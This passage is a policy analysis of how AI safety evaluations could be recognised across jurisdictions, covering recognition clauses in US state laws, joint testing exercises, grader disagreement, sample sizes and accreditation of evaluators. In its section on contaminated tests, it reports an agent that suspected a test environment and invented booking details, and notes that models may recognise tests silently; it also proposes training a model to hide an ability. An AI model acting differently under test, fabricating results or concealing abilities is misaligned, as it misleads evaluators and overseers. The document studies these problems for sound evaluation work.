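All three American state laws contain a clause for accepting another authority's rules. Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow those federal rules, and California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting duties.

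Guidance documents are normally voluntary, but under this clause a developer that chooses to follow a designated one breaks California law if it then fails to do so. Federal guidance could become binding this way without an act of Congress.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has almost the same clause, but it requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal incident report. This is a sensible addition, because New York would still get the information even though it would give up its own reporting rules.

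In the bill text, Illinois goes further. Its clause covers compliance with the whole law rather than just incident reports, and requires the state's emergency agency to designate suitable federal rules rather than merely allowing it to. But its conditions are stricter. The federal rules must also deal with catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require equivalent independent audits, so a voluntary testing framework without audits would not qualify.

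None of these clauses recognises the rules of a foreign country, or even those of another state. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would recognise both. It would protect developers from liability for certain disasters if they published safety plans and met other conditions. A developer with a similar plan could satisfy those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's substantially similar framework. It shows that legislators can write a foreign code into domestic law in a few lines. But a developer would only have to agree to be bound by the EU's requirements, and nobody in Europe would need to have found that it meets them.

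The EU also has recognition clauses, but they apply between its own laws, so, as in rail, they work within a single legal system. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives the same protection as the AI Act, so that manufacturers don't have to meet both sets of requirements. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

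### Sorting the requirements for one cyber evaluation

Suppose the AI Security Institute tests a new American model on a practice network of 40 computers. The testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it instructions in English and leave it to work without human help. It takes over the whole network in six of ten attempts. The developer is large enough for all the laws above to apply, and wants to use the report everywhere. (The model and the results are invented.)

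The rail authorities' three groups can be used here: requirements that are equivalent, those that local conditions justify, and those that nobody has resolved.

| Requirement | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: summarise the risk of a cyberattack by the model | Equivalent | The three laws define the risk in the same words |
| EU: assess the risk of cyberattacks, including those by people using the model | Unresolved | The test covered only attacks without human help |
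| South Korea: identify and assess risks | Unresolved | The duty doesn't specify what kind of test is enough |
| Illinois: annual audit | Unresolved | The test says nothing about the company's compliance |
| Incident reports: different deadlines | Unresolved | A report that is early enough for one authority may be late for another |
| All: decide how much capability is too much | Unresolved | Developers set different thresholds |
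| US federal government: protect American systems | Local conditions | Government networks differ from the practice network |
| Safeguards that work in the languages people use | Local conditions | The test was in English, with the safeguards off |
| EU: protect fundamental rights | Local conditions | EU law protects interests that a hacking test doesn't measure |
| China: acceptable answers to sensitive questions | Local conditions | The requirement reflects Chinese law and politics |

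The first two rows show how much can depend on a definition. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They count expert help to people only when it is for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks only when the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight". The cyberattack part of the definition might not apply if a criminal used the model as an assistant and directed each step of an attack on a hospital.

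The EU's Code also covers models that help human attackers. The British test therefore covers what the states ask about but only part of what the EU asks about. The AI Office could accept the results and ask for one more study comparing how far people get with and without the model. Evidence that satisfied the EU on both points would probably be enough for the states, so equivalence can run in one direction only, as it can with wheel sizes on trains.

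#### Incident deadlines

Deadlines for reporting incidents affect whether a developer can use one procedure everywhere, although they don't affect the test. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has happened, and Illinois has a similar 72-hour limit. All three states require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for an initial report, depending on the harm, with the shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

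Suppose the developer learns at noon on Monday that its model has shut down part of an electricity grid, and suppose this counts as an incident under every set of rules. It must report to the EU by noon on Wednesday and to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday. California's deadline is 12 days later. California could safely accept New York's deadline, but if New York accepted California's, it might have to wait up to 12 days longer for the report.

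Local conditions don't explain this difference in deadlines, since a runaway model is as urgent in Los Angeles as in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's law. Developers can handle the difference fairly easily by sending every authority a report by the earliest deadline. The definitions of an incident may cause more trouble, because even with a shared deadline, an authority might never receive a report that another jurisdiction requires. If thieves steal a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, the state laws require a report on that ground only if the theft leads to death or injury. The EU's Code treats the theft itself as a serious incident and requires a report within five days.

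#### Languages, rights and local conditions

Language matters much more for tests of safeguards than for tests of capabilities. If a model can take over a network when instructed in English, a French authority gains little by repeating the test in French. But how well the model's safeguards work can depend on the language. California and New York ask developers only to list the languages that a model supports. A country that wants more than a list could accept the British capability result and test the safeguards in its own languages.

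The rights-based duties are harder to classify. In rail, "local conditions" meant something physical, such as old sensors beside the track, but the EU's duty to protect people from discrimination by a recruitment system comes from its laws and values. If a different law always counted as a local condition, every country could classify all its requirements that way and recognition would achieve nothing.

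A better test is whether the difference would remain if the evaluators agreed on all their methods. The EU would still require evidence about discrimination, and China would still require evidence about what a chatbot tells people about politics. Many Europeans would regard the first requirement as legitimate and the second as censorship. A recognition agreement can't easily settle that argument, but it doesn't need to for a cyber evaluation. Each jurisdiction can keep its separate test and still accept the other's hacking result, and these differences should not become an excuse to repeat the hacking test.

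Most of the important requirements remain unresolved, but several need only an extra study or a clearer instruction from a regulator. The hardest part is deciding how much capability is too much.

### Whether countries could agree on a limit

Rail engineers can use a common target for dangerous failures per operating hour, but AI developers write their own thresholds, mostly in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's 2025 framework set one of its cyber thresholds at a model that could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's framework from the same year referred to a model that could help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

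Two companies applying these thresholds honestly could reach different decisions from the same British result of six successes in ten. OpenAI's wording would require a judgement about whether the practice network was reasonably hardened, and Google DeepMind's an estimate of how much harm real attackers would do with the model. A regulator that recognised a company's decision would be accepting the company's threshold along with the test.

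The state laws come closer to a common criterion because they share the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Those figures measure only the severity of an accident. A rail target also specifies how likely an accident can be before the risk is unacceptable, whereas the state laws require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

Adding a probability would be easy on paper. Suppose 200 criminal groups each use the model for one major attack a year, and the model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance that an attack causes more than $1 billion in damage. The expected number of extra disasters is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2 a year, which is one every five years. If the added chance is only 1 in 10,000, it is one every 50 years. The British test measures neither the number of criminals nor the strength of real companies' defences, so a regulator can't use it to determine which figure is right. Deciding whether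 a model meets a seemingly precise limit, such as one disaster in 20 years, would therefore depend on a guess.

Estimates can still be useful. Chris Canal, whose evaluation company EquiStamp has worked with the EU and British governments, told Axios that researchers start with historical data on a particular threat and then measure how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. This method at least makes people state their assumptions, so another country can change the ones it disagrees with. It works best where historical data exist. Criminals have attacked computer networks for decades, but there is no comparable record of models escaping their developers' control.

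People also disagree about who should set the limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to begin formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. Developers know their models better than any agency does, and a fixed limit could soon be out of date. But developers have a commercial interest in where the limit falls. California's law penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework, so a cautious company that promises a lot has more to lose than one that promises very little.

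Bisconti and Galisai's proposal for standards suggests a compromise in which countries share a cyber test and each decides what result is tolerable. But the harm from a frontier model doesn't stay in the country that tolerated its result. Italy can keep an unsafe locomotive off its tracks, but an attacker in a country with loose limits can use a model against an Italian hospital. This makes a common limit both more valuable and harder to agree on for AI than it was for rail.

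It may be more realistic to agree on a trigger, because authorities wouldn't then have to agree on how many disasters are acceptable. They could decide, for instance, that any model that takes over a particular practice network in at least half of its attempts must have stronger safeguards and a second evaluation before release. The EU's Code already asks developers to define measurable levels of capability, so a shared trigger would fit into it fairly easily. Authorities would have to update the network as models and defences improved, and choose the number of attempts carefully. A model whose true success rate is 40% would succeed in at least five of ten attempts about 37% of the time, so two competent laboratories could easily disagree about whether it had reached the trigger.

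## Making results from different evaluators comparable

In the hypothetical British test, a model took over a practice network in six attempts out of ten. Suppose a laboratory working for the EU's AI Office repeats the test and the model succeeds only three times. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the second laboratory may also have written a weaker prompt, stopped each attempt sooner, or counted a partial takeover as a failure. Until the two laboratories find out what caused the difference, neither authority can safely rely on the other's result.

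Real institutes ran into this problem with a much easier test. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same primary-school maths problems to the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's final answer and how much text they let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

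### Why competent evaluators get different scores

Two laboratories may test different versions of a model under the same name. Developers update models, and a company that hosts an open model may run a compressed version to save money. *Best Practice*, the guidance that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts. An average score may not reveal the difference, so the Network advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published ones and investigate any large gap.

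The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the test question, can also change the result. A model may help with a hacking task if the system prompt describes an authorised security exercise, and refuse if it doesn't. The laboratory has to decide how to count refusals. A model that refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 45 of the other 60 scores 45% if the laboratory counts refusals as failures and 75% if it leaves them out. The 75% figure may be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, unless the model refused the hardest tasks.

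Elicitation can change a score as much as a bug can. The three institutes also gave Llama a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The British institute gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's institute added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American institute told the model to reason step by step, spent longer improving the instructions, and got 82.7. None of these scores was a mistake, but a regulator relying on the British one would have underestimated the model's best performance.

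Evaluators can differ in more ways when they test an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools. They choose its tools, the number of attempts it gets, and its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a model succeeds in 60% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three. One laboratory could therefore report 60% and another 94%, even if they agreed on what the model did in every attempt.

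#### The grader

Evaluators often use a second AI model to mark the results, because people are too slow and expensive. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of marking the same 2,160 attempts at customer-service tasks. A benchmark's own scoring program and an AI grader gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of them. When the AI grader marked the same attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. A laboratory that checks only its grader's consistency could therefore be very confident in marks that another laboratory's method would often contradict.

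Scores also depend on which AI model does the grading. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of building web applications, four AI graders agreed with human reviewers between 36.1% and 86.4% of the time, while the human reviewers agreed with one another at least 88.6% of the time. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026) found that one grader gave a model 82% on a test about network faults, while two others gave it about 94%. The two that agreed were both Google models, so a second grader from the same company may not be much of a check.

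Even the software that runs a test can change the scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared results from two testing systems question by question. The results agreed closely on some benchmarks, including on which primary-school maths questions were answered correctly, but differed substantially on others.

#### Language

A translated test may no longer measure the same thing as the original. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scored 8 points higher for handling sensitive information safely in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that examined the results suspected that the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. It often failed to use the translated tools, so it would start a harmful task without finishing it. The team expected the agent to become less safe as its Farsi improved. If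 the team is right, a regulator who took the higher score as evidence of better safeguards would be mistaken.

#### Contaminated tests and models that recognise a test

If a test's questions and answers are online, a later model may have learned them during training. Its score then goes up without any improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. This contamination can make two laboratories disagree if one uses public questions and the other uses private ones. If both use the same public test, they can agree on a score that is inflated.

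In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends keeping a large proportion of test questions secret. Releasing even some of them is risky because developers can use those to generate similar questions for training. The institute suggests that impartial bodies, such as the Network's members, could keep the secret questions and run the tests.

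A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that couldn't open a flight-booking website and concluded that it was in a "demo/test environment". The agent invented the reservation details and prepared to add the flights to a calendar. A laboratory with a more convincing website might not have seen this behaviour.

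The agent in that case wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested, but the Network points out that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Measuring this is still an open research problem, according to the Network. Two laboratories with equally artificial tests could therefore agree perfectly about how a model behaves in tests and both be wrong about how it behaves with customers.

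### The joint testing exercises

The 2024 pilot was the first of three exercises by the International Network. The second, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Safety in the other languages was within about 10–15% of the English results. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up affected the scores.

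The third exercise, on agents, was published in July 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The exercise had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

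#### Fraud and leaks

Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but risky, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. Two AI graders marked the attempts, and people in the participating countries marked them separately.

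| | Larger closed model | Smaller open model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks handled safely, by language | About 33% to 57% | About 14% to 35% |
| Average across languages | About 46% | About 23% |

In the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI graders disagreed with the human markers on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human markers failed it for starting, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished.

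The human markers didn't always agree either. They disagreed about whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were much quicker than others to mark a task as impossible to judge. Since different teams marked different languages, part of the gap between languages such as Korean and French may come from differences between the markers. The results also came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to only about three tasks.

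France and South Korea tried variations. France used another model and rewrote the AI grader's instructions, because the original instructions had it identify the type of task it was marking, which the testers already knew. South Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on the larger model's safety.

#### Hacking

The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 difficult tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. All three started with ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7. Each then changed different settings to see which ones affected the results.

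The choice of benchmark mattered most. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, because the models were already stuck. Removing one of the agents' main tools had only a modest effect, because they usually found a way around it. For instance, when the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents ran Python through another tool.

Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39% but changed Model F's little. South Korea had found no temperature effect in the fraud tests, so evaluators can't draw up a fixed list of settings that are safe to ignore.

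The report's list of key findings swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F. The British institute's summary repeats the error. An authority that relied on the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models, which is a good reason to ask for the underlying results as well.

The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the logs found signs of problems with the test computers in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These problems probably made both models look less capable than they were, though a better model might have worked around them.

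The exercise was better at showing which settings matter than at showing how much two institutes' results would differ if they worked separately. One institute ran the main fraud tests for everybody, and the three teams running the hacking tests deliberately changed different things.

#### The same scenarios in Singapore and South Korea

In 2026 Singapore and South Korea made a more direct comparison. They agreed on 12 office and customer-service scenarios, three models, an AI grader and the marking criteria, but each built its own testing system. Baek and colleagues report how often each agent completed a scenario both correctly and without mishandling data:

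| Who designed the scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 points of each other, which is encouraging. The results in the sixth pair differ by 23 points, more than chance would normally produce with 60 runs in each country.

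The two testing systems differed in several ways. Singapore ended an attempt after 60 steps and South Korea after 150 messages, and one step can include several messages. Both used an AI model to play the human user, but in South Korea the agent had to call a special tool to ask the simulated user a question. Singapore also excluded 17 runs that hit its limit from the results, while South Korea had no such runs. Baek and colleagues don't establish which difference caused the gap.

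The gap is less worrying for a regulator who cares only about leaks. Model B handled data safely in all of Singapore's runs of those scenarios and in 98.3% of South Korea's, so the gap was almost entirely about whether it did the job correctly. The scoring also exaggerated that gap, because a run failed if it missed a single correctness criterion. Model B met 91.3% of the individual criteria in Singapore and 85.6% in South Korea.

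Two laboratories can also report similar overall scores when their detailed results differ. On the South Korean scenarios, Singapore's and South Korea's overall scores for Model C were less than a point apart, but the model did the job fully correctly in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of South Korea's. Authorities should therefore compare the separate parts of a result before they conclude that two laboratories agree.

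The grading went much better than in 2025. In a sample that people checked, the AI grader agreed with them on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. The models and tasks differed from those in 2025, so the two exercises aren't strictly comparable. The institutes had also made the criteria more specific. For example, the grader had to check whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than "sensitive information".

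### What the Network has standardised

The Network's best-practice document separates how evaluators mark a model's answers from how they get the model to produce them. The marking should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. The prompts and settings need to be the same only if the purpose of the test requires it.

To compare how two models respond to an ordinary customer, evaluators should give both the same prompt. To find the most damaging thing a model could do, each laboratory should look for the prompts that work best, because a common prompt may make the scores comparable but too low. When the laboratories' results differ, the higher score will usually be more informative, because it is easier to miss an ability that a model has than to bring out one it lacks. However, a leaked answer or a lenient grader can make a model seem more capable than it is.

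For elicitation, the Network advises evaluators to use two to five test items to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% of the items to improve their prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. Otherwise they may adapt the prompts to those questions and overestimate the model's abilities. It also advises them to keep full logs of the model and the AI grader, record what they changed and why, and check a sample of the grader's marks against human ones.

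The document covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and only tests that already exist. It leaves out:

- tests of agents, although much of the advice applies to them and the Network points to more detailed guidance elsewhere;
- attempts to get past safeguards;
- propensity tests;
- studies of human uplift;
- assessments that need specialist judgement, such as whether a model can work at a professional level;
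- how to interpret the results.

These gaps matter a lot for recognition. An authority could use the document to check a foreign multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge. The document would help much less with the invented British hacking test, in which an agent worked alone for many steps. It would give the AI Office no common method for checking whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal.

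Even when authorities agree on a score from a test the Network covers, they must still decide separately how much capability is too much.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to work on further best practices, particularly for agents. The work on agents is the most useful to do first, since developers increasingly sell models as agents and the joint exercises have already identified many of the problems.

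### What a report has to disclose

A foreign authority can't judge whether a test is comparable unless the report explains what the testers did. The Canadian institute's list of minimum disclosures has five parts. Here is how they might apply to the invented British test:

| What to disclose | What the British report should include |
|---|---|
| Purpose and context | Whether the test estimates what a skilled attacker could achieve or what an ordinary user would see |
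| Method | The tasks, how the testers counted success, the grader and its instructions, and how far people checked its marks |
| Model and settings | The exact version, system prompt, tools, token limit, temperature and state of the safeguards |
| Uncertainty and limits | The interval around the score, any faults in the practice network, and what the test didn't cover |
| Conflicts of interest | Whether the developer paid for the test or had any other relationship with the testers |

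*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, has a stricter requirement for AI graders. A report must at least name the model that did the marking, and for full credit, it must also state whether anyone modified that model. One reason is that AI graders can recognise answers from models in their own family and give them better marks.

The Canadian institute wants evaluators to withhold instructions for making weapons, methods for getting past safeguards, and questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators can still describe how they built and checked a secret set of questions, and perhaps publish harmless examples. A regulator abroad may need the secret material to check the result, in which case the evaluator would have to share it confidentially.

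The Network's members agree that report templates are useful, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that participants in its discussions did not agree on how flexible the templates should be. A rigid form could work well for a multiple-choice test but leave out the most important details of a hacking test. One solution would be a short common section on the model, settings and uncertainty, followed by a section specific to the kind of test.

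### How many test items two laboratories need

The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and calculates a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the laboratory repeated the test many times with different but similar questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score.

Now suppose a second laboratory uses its own 100 questions from the same large pool and gets 71%. The difference is 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 23.5 points. The laboratories probably do differ, but the difference could be trivial or enormous. The calculation is:

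12 ± 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100 + 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 100) × 100

If the second laboratory got 75% instead, the interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 19 points. That range includes zero, so the laboratories would have no firm evidence of a difference, but they couldn't conclude that they agree either, because the true difference could still be as large as 19 points. Small tests make it easy to mistake an inconclusive result for agreement, because the less data two laboratories collect, the less likely they are to find a difference.

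To show agreement, they first have to decide how much difference they can tolerate. Suppose they choose 5 points. They want at most a 5% chance of declaring agreement if the true difference is 5 points or more, and a 90% chance of declaring it if there is no difference at all. If the true score is 80% in both laboratories and each uses separate, independent questions, each needs about:

(1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,400 questions

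If two evaluators each used only 100 questions, they couldn't show that their results agree within 5 points, even if both got exactly 80%, because the uncertainty in the difference would be about 9 points either way.

Sharing the questions helps a lot. If both laboratories get the same result on a question, that question adds nothing to the difference between their scores. The number they need therefore depends on how often their results differ:

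| Questions on which the laboratories get different results | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|
| 32%, as if the results were unrelated | About 1,400 |
| 20% | About 870 |
| 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | About 220 |

These figures assume that the disagreements go equally in both directions. If the two laboratories share questions, both will repeat any mistake in the answer key. They could use mostly shared questions and add some private ones to catch such mistakes.

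Running the same question ten times gives a better estimate of how the model does on that question, but not of how it would do on others. The two hacking benchmarks in the 2025 exercise had only 119 tasks between them, so even with ten attempts at each task, they were far too small to show agreement within 5 points unless the laboratories differed on very few tasks. If the authorities could tolerate a 10-point difference, the numbers in the table would fall to a quarter, and 119 shared tasks would be about enough if results differed on 11% of them.

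The Network's advice to reserve questions for the final result makes this harder. A 100-question test might leave only 25 for the final score. If the model got 20 of these right, the 95% interval would be about 61% to 91%. Recognition will therefore require larger tests, or authorities that are open about how uncertain the results of small tests are.

### Proficiency tests for AI evaluators

Other fields check whether laboratories get comparable results by giving them the same sample. For example, to check laboratories that measure lead in drinking water, an organiser mixes a large batch of water with a known amount of lead, bottles it, confirms that the bottles are practically identical, and sends one to each laboratory. The laboratories measure the lead without knowing the right answer or comparing results.

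The organiser then divides each laboratory's error by a standard deviation that it has set for the exercise. If the right answer is 10 micrograms per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 10.4 gets a score of 0.8. One that reports 11.2 gets 2.4, and one that reports 8.2 gets −3.6. A score between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory. Beyond 3 in either direction, the laboratory has to find out what went wrong, and scores in between are a warning. (The figures for the water are invented, but the scoring method is common.)

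The Network's 2024 pilot was close to this, except that nobody had set a right answer or a pass mark. A simple version for AI evaluators could use an open model, so that every laboratory could download an identical copy and check that the file hadn't changed. It could have three rounds:

1. **Marking.** Every laboratory marks the same 300 records of agents at work. Experts have already agreed on the correct marks. The records include awkward cases, such as an agent that claims to have sent an email but didn't.
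2. **Running a fixed test.** Every laboratory runs the same 300 secret questions ten times, with the same prompts, settings and grader. The organiser gets the expected score from its own repeated runs.
3. **Elicitation.** Every laboratory tries to get the best performance out of the model within the same limits on staff time and computing.

Separate rounds would help a laboratory find the cause of a bad result. If it marked the records well but failed the second round, it should look at how it hosts the model or extracts the answers. In the second round, ten runs of 300 questions would keep random variation in a laboratory's score to about one percentage point or less. If the expected score were 62% and the organiser set the standard deviation at 3 points, a laboratory that scored 55% would be 2.3 standard deviations below the expected score and would receive a warning.

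In the third round, the average result can't serve as the right answer, because every laboratory might miss the same ability. The organiser could instead train the model to solve an unusual but harmless kind of puzzle, then train it to hide this ability unless asked in a particular way. This would be like adding a known amount of lead to the water. A laboratory that found the hidden ability would show some skill at elicitation, although a real model might hide an ability in a way that is harder to detect.

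The ten members of the Network could run a first round without a treaty, since they already know how to share tests and logs. They should keep the questions secret and replace them for each round. They should also exchange logs afterwards, as the three institutes did in 2024, because Singapore would not be able to tell from a bad score that its software was misreading the model's answers.

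## Qualifying evaluators and giving them access

A proficiency test shows that a laboratory got the right answer at least once. An authority abroad also needs to know that the laboratory will work as carefully next year, and that the developer paying for a test can't influence the result. Accreditation addresses both, and accreditation bodies in most of the world already recognise each other's work. But accreditation doesn't give a laboratory access to the models it needs to test. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute lost early access to new American models because the White House objected, although nobody had questioned the institute's competence.

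### How accreditation bodies check one another

A laboratory usually seeks accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration. Assessors from the national accreditation body read its procedures, watch its staff run tests, and trace some finished reports back to the original records. The standard for firms that certify products is ISO/IEC 17065, and the standard for firms that certify management systems is ISO/IEC 17021-1.

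The accreditation body must also meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Its counterparts in other countries typically send a team every four years to inspect its offices and accompany its assessors on visits. When British regulators receive a report from an accredited laboratory in Brazil, they are relying on both the Brazilian accreditation body that assessed the laboratory and the foreign experts who assessed that body.

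Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran the international arrangements for testing, calibration, medical testing and inspection, and IAF ran those for certification and verification. On 1 January 2026 they merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which runs a single arrangement with the same scope. Existing accreditations remain valid, the old marks can stay in use during the transition, and regional groups still carry out the peer evaluations. The merger changes little for laboratories, but anyone drafting an AI law or agreement should now refer to the new arrangement.

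The arrangement commits accreditation bodies to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", which slightly overstates its reach, because a government doesn't have to accept a test report unless a law or treaty requires it. Peer evaluation also gives accreditation bodies a reason to be lenient, since a body that criticises another this year may be inspected by it a few years later.

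### What an accreditation body could check now

Much of ISO/IEC 17025 would suit an AI laboratory as it stands.

| What the standard requires | Could an AI evaluator meet it now? |
|---|---|
| Impartiality and confidentiality | Yes, although a private evaluator may depend on a few developers for most of its income |
| Records that let someone else follow the work | Yes, because software can log every prompt and answer |
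| Competent staff | Partly, because nobody has agreed what qualifications a tester needs |
| Suitable, validated methods | For some automated tests |
| An estimate of uncertainty | For fixed sets of questions, but rarely for attempts to get past safeguards |
| Comparison with other laboratories | Only through occasional joint exercises |

The lack of agreed test methods is the biggest problem, but it need not prevent all accreditation. The standard lets a laboratory use its own method if it first validates it, which means showing that the method suits its purpose. Suppose a laboratory uses automated questions to test what open models know about chemistry. To validate this method, it could follow the International Network's guidance, vary the settings and the grader to see how much the score changes, and repeat the test on a model whose score other laboratories have already established. An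 accreditation body could examine this work and accredit the laboratory for that one test. The accreditation wouldn't cover tests of hacking by agents or studies of human uplift.

Elicitation is harder to accredit because it depends on the testers' ingenuity as well as their procedures. Pathologists also use judgement when they look for cancer in a tissue sample, yet accreditation bodies do assess pathology laboratories. They check the specialists' training, whether colleagues review difficult cases, and how well the laboratory does on samples with a known diagnosis. An AI evaluator's accreditation could rest on similar evidence, including its results on a model with a deliberately hidden ability.

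Accreditation for in-house methods wouldn't make results comparable, though. Even if two laboratories each validated a different hacking test well, a regulator would still have to work out whether the tests measured the same thing.

Companies can already get certification for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit it. These audits can establish that a developer has a procedure for testing its models and follows it, but not how dangerous a model is.

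The 2026 incidents during testing, including the one in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), have also made secure containment part of an evaluator's competence.

Government institutes could copy peer evaluation without waiting for formal accreditation. For example, staff from the Canadian institute could spend two weeks in London, watch a test from beginning to end, and mark some of the logs themselves. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) already includes plans to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition".

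### Notified bodies and Illinois auditors

The number of notified bodies under the EU's AI Act is uncertain because member states designate them one at a time and no official total appears to be available. A country first needs an authority to designate them, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that follows the Act, describes appointing the relevant authorities as one of the member states' first tasks. In August 2025, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, bodies that assess medical devices warned that some countries were behind, which could delay approvals of devices containing AI. The Commission has since planned guidelines on the competences notified bodies need and how countries should designate them.

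The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the company's competitors. Its managers and assessors can't be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, and it can't offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must also have enough in-house expertise to judge any work it subcontracts.

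Evaluators of frontier models don't have to meet these rules. Applying the rules would make evaluators more independent but might leave very few to choose from, because the people who know how to test a frontier model have often worked for a developer or helped one design its tests. A shorter ban might be more practical, such as one that stops people from evaluating a model they worked on or a company they left within the past two years.

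Illinois relies more on experience. The version of the audit clause that the state Senate passed requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. It doesn't require accreditation, a licence or an examination. An accounting firm with a few suitable specialists under contract might therefore qualify, as might a small safety laboratory that had learned how to audit.

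The auditor's report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them, the methods, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. A lead auditor must sign it. These details would help a foreign authority decide how much weight to give the report.

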